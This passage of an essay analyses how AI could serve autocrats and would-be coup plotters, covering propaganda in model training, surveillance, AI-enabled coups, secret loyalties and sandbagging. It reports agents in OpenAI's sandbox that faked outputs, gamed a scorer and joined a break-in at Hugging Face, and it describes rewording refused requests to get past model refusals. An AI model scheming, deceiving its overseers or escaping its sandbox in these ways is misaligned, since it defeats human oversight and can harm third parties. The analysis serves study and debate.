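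To see how such text affects a model, the researchers gave Llama 2, a freely available American model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. After 64,000, it called China a democratic country, whereas the original had called it autocratic.

Commercial models show the same tendency. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both Chinese and English, research assistants who did not know which was which picked the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. Co-author Solomon Messing reran the main tests on 2026 models and found that the pattern held and that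 newer models had memorised more state-media phrases than older ones. Nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model without the state's text for comparison, so the text's role has to be inferred, but the retraining experiment is good evidence for it.

This kind of slant probably changes few people's minds by itself, as the basic income experiment suggests, but it is harder to notice where newspapers and search engines share it.

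### Facial recognition and unrest

Watching a whole population used to take many people. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end, about one for every 60 inhabitants. A state could assign an AI agent to every citizen to read their messages and look for early signs of disloyalty. No state is known to have gone that far, but China has used narrower AI against protest for years.

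The best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of security agencies' facial recognition purchases, drawn from a database of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, local agencies bought more facial recognition in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

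It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers got round this by using the weather. When unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility affect whether people in a given prefecture come out too, and the police can't choose the weather. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather should have produced each quarter. They then checked whether the same weather produced less of it in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. Their main estimate was roughly:

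effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of facial recognition

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. The margin of error for this reduction is wide, from almost none to about half. When prefectures had bought cameras along with the software, the estimated reduction was at least half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

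Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not reduce unrest either. If rich or well-run prefectures simply bought more technology and had fewer protests, these purchases would also have been associated with less unrest. A firm that won a first security contract following unrest had, within two years, produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues therefore describe a loop in which spending on repression funds better AI, which in turn aids repression. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

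The technology in the study dates from the 2010s and could match faces but not follow a conversation. A state with a large police force did not need anything close to near-AGI to reduce unrest. The study is much weaker evidence about a small group that has no police force to act on a match.

Other research suggests that people still do some of this work better than technology. Xu's later experiments, described in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from political activity, and that people find digital surveillance less intrusive, so it can spread with little resistance. But SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* reports that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where China had more neighbourhood surveillance workers, while extra cameras made no such difference. The workers know the residents and can reassure them or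 promise to deal with a grievance. Cities that track these workers digitally have had fewer protests, according to Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center (2026). The deterrent effect of digital surveillance may also wear off. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026) found that monitoring in China made people more compliant in everyday matters, but less so as they got used to it.

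### Police systems in autocracies and democracies

Chinese police are trying to move from identifying protesters to predicting protests. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) describes a patent from police in Fujian province for a system that combines sound sensors, surveillance cameras and official reports to spot "potential mass incidents" early. The patent is evidence of what the police want, but nobody has publicly measured whether the system works. The Insider reports that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus are also building AI into the systems they use to control citizens.

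Democracies use related tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six systems from the original idea to daily operation: Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States; the vans from which British police scan faces in the street; SlimmeCheck, a Dutch tool for screening welfare applications; Lavender, which the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants; the platform that flags people to police in China's Xinjiang region; and Sfera, the facial recognition system in Moscow's metro.

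The researchers found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in both types of government, in different combinations, though they had expected the features to differ sharply. Agencies took data the state had collected for administration and used it for policing. Staff ignored procedures meant to give a human the final say, and gaps in the law left misuse unpunished. It was hard to hold anyone accountable for some systems because a single military or security agency ran them, and for others because so many companies and departments were involved that nobody was responsible.

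These six cases show that a would-be dictator in a democracy might be able to inherit a surveillance system and remove its restrictions, rather than build one from nothing. They cannot show how common these problems are, because there are only six and they were chosen partly because public documents existed. A British police van is also not equivalent to the Xinjiang platform, since British citizens can sue the police or vote out the government.

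### The case that AI serves autocrats badly

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can help a regime identify and silence opponents, at least in the short run, but doubt that it can reliably predict who will become an opponent. A system that scores people for risk needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is low, the police harass many harmless people, which causes resentment. If it is high, they miss real organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

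The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10 million adults and 1,000 of them would organise a protest. A system with a low cut-off flags 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of everyone else. The police then have a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on it is an organiser. If they raise the cut-off until the system wrongly flags only 0.05 percent of everyone else, the list includes about 5,000 other people, but perhaps only 500 of the organisers.

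A better system might catch 900 organisers while flagging only 5,000 others. The trade-off would still exist, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but both kinds of error would matter less. How much a false alarm hurts the ruler also depends on what the police do next. Jailing 100,000 innocent people could start the uprising that the ruler feared, while sending them a warning probably would not. An AI agent could also look more closely at each of the 100,000, which the Stasi could never have afforded to do.

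Local officials make the errors worse. Beijing judges them by whether they prevent unrest, so they have good reason to tighten controls too far and manipulate the figures they report. When the public reacts, the central government abruptly loosens the rules and uses propaganda to repair the damage. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. After almost three years of strict controls, protests spread across the country in November 2022. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the policy.

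It isn't a clean test of predictive AI, because lockdowns were a deliberate policy and the economy was also under strain. But it shows that people in one of the world's most heavily monitored countries could still discover that they agreed and act on it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* similarly concludes that controlling the digital world has not given China full control of what people do offline.

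Repression also damages the information that AI learns from. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that a ruler who punishes dissent teaches people to hide their opinions, and then does not know what they think. That is why some authoritarian governments secretly run opinion polls and set up petition systems. Eddie Yang, who also worked on the state-media study, tested whether AI solves this problem. His abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most in crises, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix the loss.

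Newer models may depend less on honest data from the country being monitored. They learn from text from all over the world, including places where people speak freely, so a model can recognise a call to protest even if censors have deleted every local example. Liu and colleagues' study offers some support for this. When they asked the Chinese models to classify political requests instead of helping with them, the three that never refused correctly recognised plain criticism as non-mobilising 95 percent of the time. Facial recognition depends even less on honesty, since a camera can identify someone at a protest whatever he tells a pollster. People may also tell a chatbot things they would never post. When a chatbot refuses a critical request, the chance of an open complaint is lost, as Liu and colleagues point out, but the company that runs it can still record who asked.

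This reply is convincing about finding people who have already written or done something, but much less so about people who keep their opinions to themselves. Even a very capable model can only guess at those opinions from indirect signs, and the ruler has no honest survey to check the guess against. A regime with excellent AI could therefore catch most organisers year after year and still misjudge how many people would join a protest once it began. Even a correct prediction is of limited use unless somebody acts on it, and as Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) emphasises, the people who enforce a ruler's orders can shirk, disobey or change sides.

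### AI in the hands of citizens

Citizens can also use AI to watch the government. Page suggests they could use it to check a politician's claims against the evidence and his past statements, which used to take time and expertise. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions made them better at telling true information from false. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so AI's advantage may be mostly convenience. In Brazil, activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor* in 2016. Its software, Rosie, checks legislators' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. Rosie depends on public access to expense records, which a dictatorship can keep secret.

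AI censorship is also fairly easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated program to reword requests that models had refused, with up to 64 attempts at each. In English, the program got an answer from the Chinese models 74.5 percent of the time. That preliminary test used requests about authoritarian politics rather than ordinary activism, so the same weakness could help someone planning repression. A citizen with a decent computer can also avoid the domestic company's filter by running a foreign model at home, though the model will still contain any state propaganda it absorbed in training.

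The political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose work Liu and colleagues draw on, has shown that censorship can succeed just by making information tiresome to get, because most people give up. A determined dissident may need only one successful attempt to learn what happened at a banned protest, but she can't gather a large crowd unless thousands of less determined people learn it too.

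## Replacing the people a ruler depends on

A ruler with a list of suspected organisers still needs police to arrest them. He also needs soldiers to guard the capital, officials to run the ministries, and workers whose taxes pay for all of it. Any of these people can refuse openly, or can quietly fail on purpose, as when a policeman knocks on the wrong door or a clerk loses a file. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic functions of a democratic state, such as keeping order and collecting taxes, depend on widespread voluntary compliance, and that a totalitarian state still needs people to staff its security services.

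Rulers have usually tried to protect themselves by choosing loyal subordinates over capable ones. A mediocre general is safer than one who wins wars, because few soldiers would follow him in a coup. But armies led this way lose battles, and governments staffed this way cope badly with crises. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. The trade-off has given everyone else some protection, since an incompetent regime is worse at hunting down its opponents.

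*The AI Autocrat* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier, considers how AI might free dictators from this trade-off. In a summary on his own site, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Gunitsky says a ruler can either use AI to monitor the people who work for him so closely that he can risk employing talented ones, or replace his subordinates with AI.

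### Watching subordinates

An AI system can detect that a local official has started spending more or meeting different people, without relying on informants who have interests of their own. China tried a similar system called Zero Trust. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. He thinks it probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. They began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

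So the people being monitored still had enough power to get rid of the system. A dictator would face the same resistance from a bureaucracy he needs every day. Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty. Stolen money usually ends up in a bank account or a house, whereas an officer who has privately decided not to fire on a crowd may leave no trace of that decision until he is ordered to fire.

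In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants in democracies can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. Records about civil servants used to sit in separate systems, but AI can combine and analyse them. An illiberal leader can then identify and punish large numbers of people he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect officials' independence.

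False alarms are also a problem here, and a mistaken accusation is more dangerous for a ruler when the suspect commands a tank division. A loyal general who learns that a computer has marked him as a traitor has a good reason to turn against the ruler. Even if the accusation is correct, the ruler still needs somebody to make the arrest, and so might prefer to do without subordinates altogether.

### Putting machines in their place

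In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova, a television editor, ran onto the set of the evening news with a hand-drawn anti-war sign. Gunitsky and Schneier contrast her with the AI-generated newsreaders at RT, a Russian state network. RT's head, Margarita Simonyan, said in 2024 that a growing number of its newsreaders were AI-generated, and she was pleased that they need no salary and that the police will never search their homes. An AI newsreader won't protest on air, but reading a script aloud is one of the easier jobs to automate, and somebody at RT still decides what the script says.

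Some governments have much larger plans. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither government has yet shown that it can do this. Democracies are automating too. In another 2026 essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration.

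The dictatorship argument depends most on whom the replacements obey. *AI-enabled coups* warns of singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one leader rather than the law or an institution. A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human subordinates, but his engineers could build loyalty into an AI workforce from the start. After taking power, he could also replace the human allies who had helped him.

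The paper gives three examples of how this might happen, none of which requires a leader who is already planning a coup. In an AI company, managers reject ethical limits that would slow the work, so the systems follow any legal instruction. In an army racing to match a rival, officials buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict. In a government, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

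Demands for obedience can sound reasonable, because presidents and generals do have legitimate authority. It is also hard to say what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities themselves disagree about the law. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to its human operators. Once no operators remain, preventing a coup would require systems that sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is lawful. Armies may be reluctant to buy them. (*AI-enabled coups* also worries about secret loyalties, which a developer hides in apparently neutral systems, and about a few people having exclusive access to the best AI.)

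The government example requires much less than the military one, which needs robots that can fully replace soldiers, because officials do most of their work at a desk.

### How much automation changes the odds

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a plotter might want machines. Suppose a plan to cancel an election needs the cooperation of 20 key people, including army commanders, police chiefs and the head of the electoral commission. Each refuses with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, and a single refusal stops the plan. In general:

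chance that everyone complies = (1 − chance that one person refuses)^(number of people)

0.9^20 = 0.12, or 12 percent

Now suppose that AI does 15 of the 20 jobs and never refuses. Only five people still have a choice:

0.9^5 = 0.59, or 59 percent

The plan has become almost five times as likely to work, although nobody has become any more loyal.

Real people do not decide independently whether to obey, so refusals tend to come in groups. *AI-enabled coups* notes that soldiers in mature democracies remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. An officer who expects a coup to fail has every reason to refuse to join it, but one who expects everybody else to go along may think that refusing would send him to prison for nothing. Kulveit and colleagues add that whole organisations, not only individuals, can refuse orders.

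Suppose the average chance of refusal stays at 10 percent but depends on whether people expect the plan to succeed. Half the time it looks likely to succeed, and each person has only a 1 percent chance of refusing. The other half of the time it looks doomed, and the chance is 19 percent. In the most extreme case, everyone involved makes the same choice.

| How people decide | Chance of success with 20 people | Chance with 5 people and 15 machines |
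|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 59% |
| Influenced by a shared mood | 42% | 65% |
| All the same way | 90% | 90% |

The more closely people follow one another, the less a plotter gains by replacing most of them. But if the remaining five know that automation will get the other 15 jobs done whatever they do, refusing may seem pointless. If this halves each person's chance of refusing, to 5 percent, and they still decide independently, the plan has a 77 percent chance of succeeding.

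The result also depends on the assumption that a single refusal would stop the plot. A plotter who needed only 18 of the original 20 people, in any combination, would have a 68 percent chance of success before automating anything. He would gain most from automating the jobs in which one person's refusal could stop the plot.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues describe how a state can also stop needing people through gradual disempowerment, without anyone plotting it. Today a state that wants a skilled workforce builds schools, and one that wants a motivated mass army has a reason to extend political rights. The researchers think investment in education and the rule of law did much to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

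AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI does much of the work, it also generates much of the tax revenue, and the state has less reason to educate people. Unlike machines, police and soldiers come from the population they control and may sympathise with it. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, people may find them too complicated to challenge without its help. Many of these changes would look like improvements at the time, with less petty corruption and better public services. A government that didn't adopt them might also fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue but have less and less influence on what the state does.

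Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and giving everybody an income, would make citizens depend on the state, while the state would no longer depend on them for money.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of online essays, makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Countries that get most of their money from oil or minerals, known as rentier states, can neglect their people because they have little need to tax them. Governments and companies that depend on AI revenue would lose their incentive to invest in people. The shift would show up in where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

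Oil countries have turned out very differently, though. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat for decades afterwards, and both later earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers faced, since a credible danger of revolt pushed Gulf monarchs to build welfare states. Norway did better still, because it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil.

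*The Intelligence Curse* replies that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove the danger of revolt, and that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can always withdraw them. A petrostate also has some reason to develop its people's skills, because its oil will run out, and a state funded by AI lacks that reason. This argument is persuasive for an autocracy that has already automated its police, but less so for an established democracy, since Norway's experience suggests that voters who control the government when the money arrives can secure a share of it.

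Workers might not lose bargaining power as soon as AI starts replacing them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Near-AGI could therefore leave many workers in a stronger position for a while. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

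*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to war. It argues that guns helped democracy spread by making large numbers of ordinary men more useful than a few armoured knights, and that robot soldiers could reverse the change. One commenter pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another argued that no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. A ruler whose modern economy depends on human workers cannot easily do that. A ruler who needed only minerals, electricity and robots might be able to, but only with AI and robots good enough to run nearly everything.

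### Engineers and foreign suppliers

Until then, even a heavily automated state needs people to build, repair and retrain its systems. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, and they can influence which threats he hears about and whom the software marks for arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future mutiny, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could hold back alerts for a few hours or make a recognition system fail at the critical moment.

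When IT specialists began to leave Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government tried to keep them by letting them defer conscription, exempting their firms from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. As Gunitsky explains, an AI system may need only a few engineers, but a regime can't know in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

This is a serious objection, but it does not make the ruler depend on thousands of people again. If the 15 machines in the earlier calculation need three engineers, eight people must comply instead of five, and the plan's chance of success falls from 59 to 43 percent, which is still much better than 12 percent. The engineers may be harder to replace than the commanders were, but the plotter has fewer people to pay and watch.

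Most autocracies cannot build the best AI and would have to rent it. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than the party, build the leading models. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans under American law. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could cut off foreigners' access to advanced models.

Gunitsky notes that rulers have often trusted foreign guards more than their own people. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign guards have no relatives among the people they are ordered to suppress. If a ruler relied instead on AI run by a foreign cloud company, that company's government might order it to cut him off, whereas a mercenary's home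 government cannot normally disarm him overnight from abroad. The ruler could reduce this risk by running a freely available model on his own computers, but he would then need his own engineers to maintain it, and they could threaten him as the Praetorian Guard threatened Roman emperors.

### Agents that disobey

The calculation also assumed that the machines always do as they are told, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

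OpenAI was using exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could attack software. It ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. On 8 July, an agent that had found no legitimate way to complete its task set up a message board on an internal server, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within hours, they had a method of cheating that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to trick the automatic scorer, on the mistaken assumption that it would fail them if it detected the cheating.

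Some agents ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had faked while testing ways to hide their actions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

A dictator might recognise the problem, because officials with impossible targets also falsify their figures and cover for one another. The agents were very capable, but OpenAI could not count on them to stay within their limits, so the loyalty-competence trade-off may persist in a new form. They also failed together, as copies of one model are likely to do. If the 15 machines in the calculation also had a 10 percent chance of all failing at once, the plan's chance of success would fall from 59 to 53 percent. The drop is small because one shared risk of failure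 lowers the chance of success much less than 15 separate ones.

This kind of disobedience should give citizens little reassurance. The agents broke the rules to get a better score, not because they objected to the job. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes one exception, an agent that stayed out of the attack after reasoning, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." A soldier who refuses to fire for that reason protects the crowd, but an agent that falsifies its results to get a better score may make a dictatorship less efficient without protecting anyone.

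The test was also unusually likely to produce bad behaviour. OpenAI had removed the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, as Schneier noted in July. According to the LessWrong discussion, the investigators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the activity. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

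AI that could maintain and improve itself would take away the engineers' leverage. *AI-enabled coups* argues that once AI can do AI research, a company could replace its human researchers and give only a few senior leaders access to the best systems. Those leaders could then develop better systems on their own. Gunitsky doubts that AI will run itself in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who was convinced that it soon would.

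A ruler who dismissed his engineers would have to rely on AI to check AI. The Hugging Face investigators had too much material to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One AI analysis did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second suggested that the first might have been too harsh. The human investigators noticed the problem, but a ruler without engineers would have nobody to notice it for him.

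## Routes by which a small group could take power

Anyone who wants to replace soldiers and officials with AI must first get control of the AI. A general, an elected president and the head of an AI company start from very different positions and face different opponents. One way to get control is to build an AI workforce that openly obeys its leader. *AI-enabled coups* describes two others, secret loyalty and exclusive access, which could help on almost any route to power.

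### Secret loyalty and exclusive access

A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the organisation that uses it but obeys somebody else. An army might own thousands of such systems and see nothing wrong until the systems received an order from outside the chain of command.

The head of an AI company is the person best placed to plant a secret loyalty in AI systems. In the paper's account, he first replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then tells these systems to build a next generation that obeys him secretly, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. An army later buys one of these successors. The army may test it thoroughly, but by then several generations of capable AI may have worked on passing the tests.

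In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought this would be very hard with the technology of the time. Researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Planting it in a major commercial model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which other staff would probably have noticed. The second obstacle is already shrinking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. People still lead the rest, so many staff at such a company would still be in a position to notice a plot.

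Nobody knows whether inspectors would find a well-hidden loyalty in an AI model. Detection tools will improve, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or may lack access to the model's inner workings and training data.

Exclusive access means a few people can use far better AI than everyone else. The number of companies at the frontier could shrink because training costs keep rising, or because a government merges their projects for security reasons. The leading company might then keep abilities such as hacking and weapons design from the public and most of its own staff, while the chief executive or the head of state demanded an unrestricted version. If that model was also secretly loyal, it could do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

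So far no company has pulled far ahead. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Secrets also leak. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026 security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. A month later Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. Hadshar adds that if progress comes to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing a model uses while it runs, many more companies could reach the frontier.

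### A military coup with AI forces

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, according to *AI-enabled coups*. Some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. A general or head of state with armed machines would have a force that did not need to be persuaded.

Someone plotting to seize power could gain military force in several ways. The army might buy robots that obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal, or robots that are secretly loyal to the plotter. A plotter with much better hacking tools than anyone else might break into the army's machines. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president whose legislature opposes him disables some of the military's AI systems, takes over the rest and imposes martial law. Hacking so many machines at once would be more plausible if one company's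 AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because they might share software and therefore flaws.

A small group could also build a private army in secret. Today this takes many people and a long time, so somebody notices. If AI and robots did all the designing and manufacturing, there might be no human witnesses. The paper describes a hypothetical company that has automated its own workforce and built a huge industrial base. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones that neutralise key military and government officials. This depends on robots that can run factories without people, so it is probably the most distant of these dangers.

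In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that the US military will hand over enough of its weapons to AI to make itself vulnerable. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People operate most of the equipment, and it generally isn't connected to the internet. Even the drones that the military calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them.

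New technology also reaches the military slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the command system for nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler is writing about AI that turns on humans, but his argument also counts against a human hacker, who would find little to hack. It is weaker against a president who, as commander-in-chief, can influence what the army buys without hacking anything. If a few battalions can be enough for a coup, a few thousand machines around the capital might be too. The president would still have to win before the much larger human army chose a side, and as long as people carry most of the weapons, they are the most likely to stop him.

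A plotter might therefore do better to mislead soldiers than to replace them. Coups often succeed by appearing to have already succeeded. In another scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, most of the military relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already settled.

The earlier example of a plan that needs 20 people shows how much this might help. When the plan was as likely to look doomed as to look promising, it worked 42 percent of the time. If the plotter can guarantee the favourable mood, in which each person has only a 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance becomes:

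0.99^20 = 0.82, or 82 percent

That is better than the 65 percent he would get by automating 15 of the 20 jobs and doing nothing to influence the mood. Judging by these invented numbers, a plotter who controlled what officers believed about one another would hardly need robots. The trick could still fail quickly if a few officers phoned friends in other units and heard a different story.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

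An elected leader can concentrate power without a sudden coup by removing the checks on it one at a time, a process called democratic backsliding. In extreme cases it ends in an executive coup, such as the closure of the legislature. Coups have become less common in recent decades, while concern about backsliding has grown.

This leader already commands the police and has lawful access to the state's records. AI would mainly let him do more with the powers he has. *AI-enabled coups* points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A tax office with enough staff for only a thousand detailed audits a year could use AI agents to audit every donor to the opposition, and each audit might be legal.

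A large staff of AI systems could also search the law for loopholes and plan the order in which to weaken each check on a leader's power, so that every step had an innocent explanation. In an electoral commission, AI systems that obeyed the leader would replace people whose job is to restrain him. AI may also make both coups and backsliding more likely by causing mass job losses, international tension and bitter new disputes over questions such as whether AI systems should have rights.

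In the paper's scenario, a head of state takes over all frontier AI development on grounds of national security, and his party wins landslides with perfectly judged messages. He spies on the public, takes selected opponents to court and blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he carried out himself. He uses the attack as an excuse for emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

The landslides are the least believable part. Chatbots have moved few votes in experiments on presidential elections, and voters in a free country can ignore them or listen to the other side. He would probably have to control the media before AI could win him landslides. But the lawsuits, the spying and the emergency powers do not depend on persuading voters.

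Courts, legislators, regional governments and voters can stop a leader like this, and they have time because he moves slowly. He may lose an election halfway through. The last step is also dangerous for him, because he has to break the law openly and everyone else has to choose a side.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted within hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It credited the failure of martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

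Yoon's soldiers carried out his orders half-heartedly, which obedient machines would not have done. But he also acted while the legislature and the courts could still defy him. A more patient leader might first spend years using AI to weaken both, and then have little need for soldiers.

### A company leader acting alone

Private companies build the most capable AI, which raises the question of whether one of them could overpower a state. Cotra, who also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it could happen if AI starts to speed up AI research enormously. A lead of a few months would then be worth much more than it is today:

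lead in capability = lead in time × speed of progress

If a company is three months ahead and automated research makes progress ten times faster, its lead equals 30 months of progress at today's pace. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and Cotra stresses that the outcome depends heavily on how fast progress becomes.

Police and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. Cotra writes that if only one company's systems were good enough, people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If those systems obeyed the company's chief executive, the government would in effect have handed its work to foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

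One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies was much more likely. Similarly, nonplus considers company leaders less dangerous than heads of government, because the state can notice a company's growing power and step in.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force a leading AI company to withdraw its best models. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for showing the government top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes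 the result as licensing in practice.

State governments can act too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin report.

The June order dealt with models the government already knew about, so it is weaker evidence about models that a company uses only internally, which could be more dangerous. Outsiders can be slow to learn what happens inside a company. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this in late September.

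Government delay would matter more if AI progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a government that took a month to work out what a company had built and decide how to respond would fall behind by ten months' worth of progress at today's pace. A company leader trying to take power is most likely to fail while he is strong enough to alarm the government but not yet strong enough to resist it. Much of the disagreement about this route is over how long that period would last.

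### A government and a company acting together

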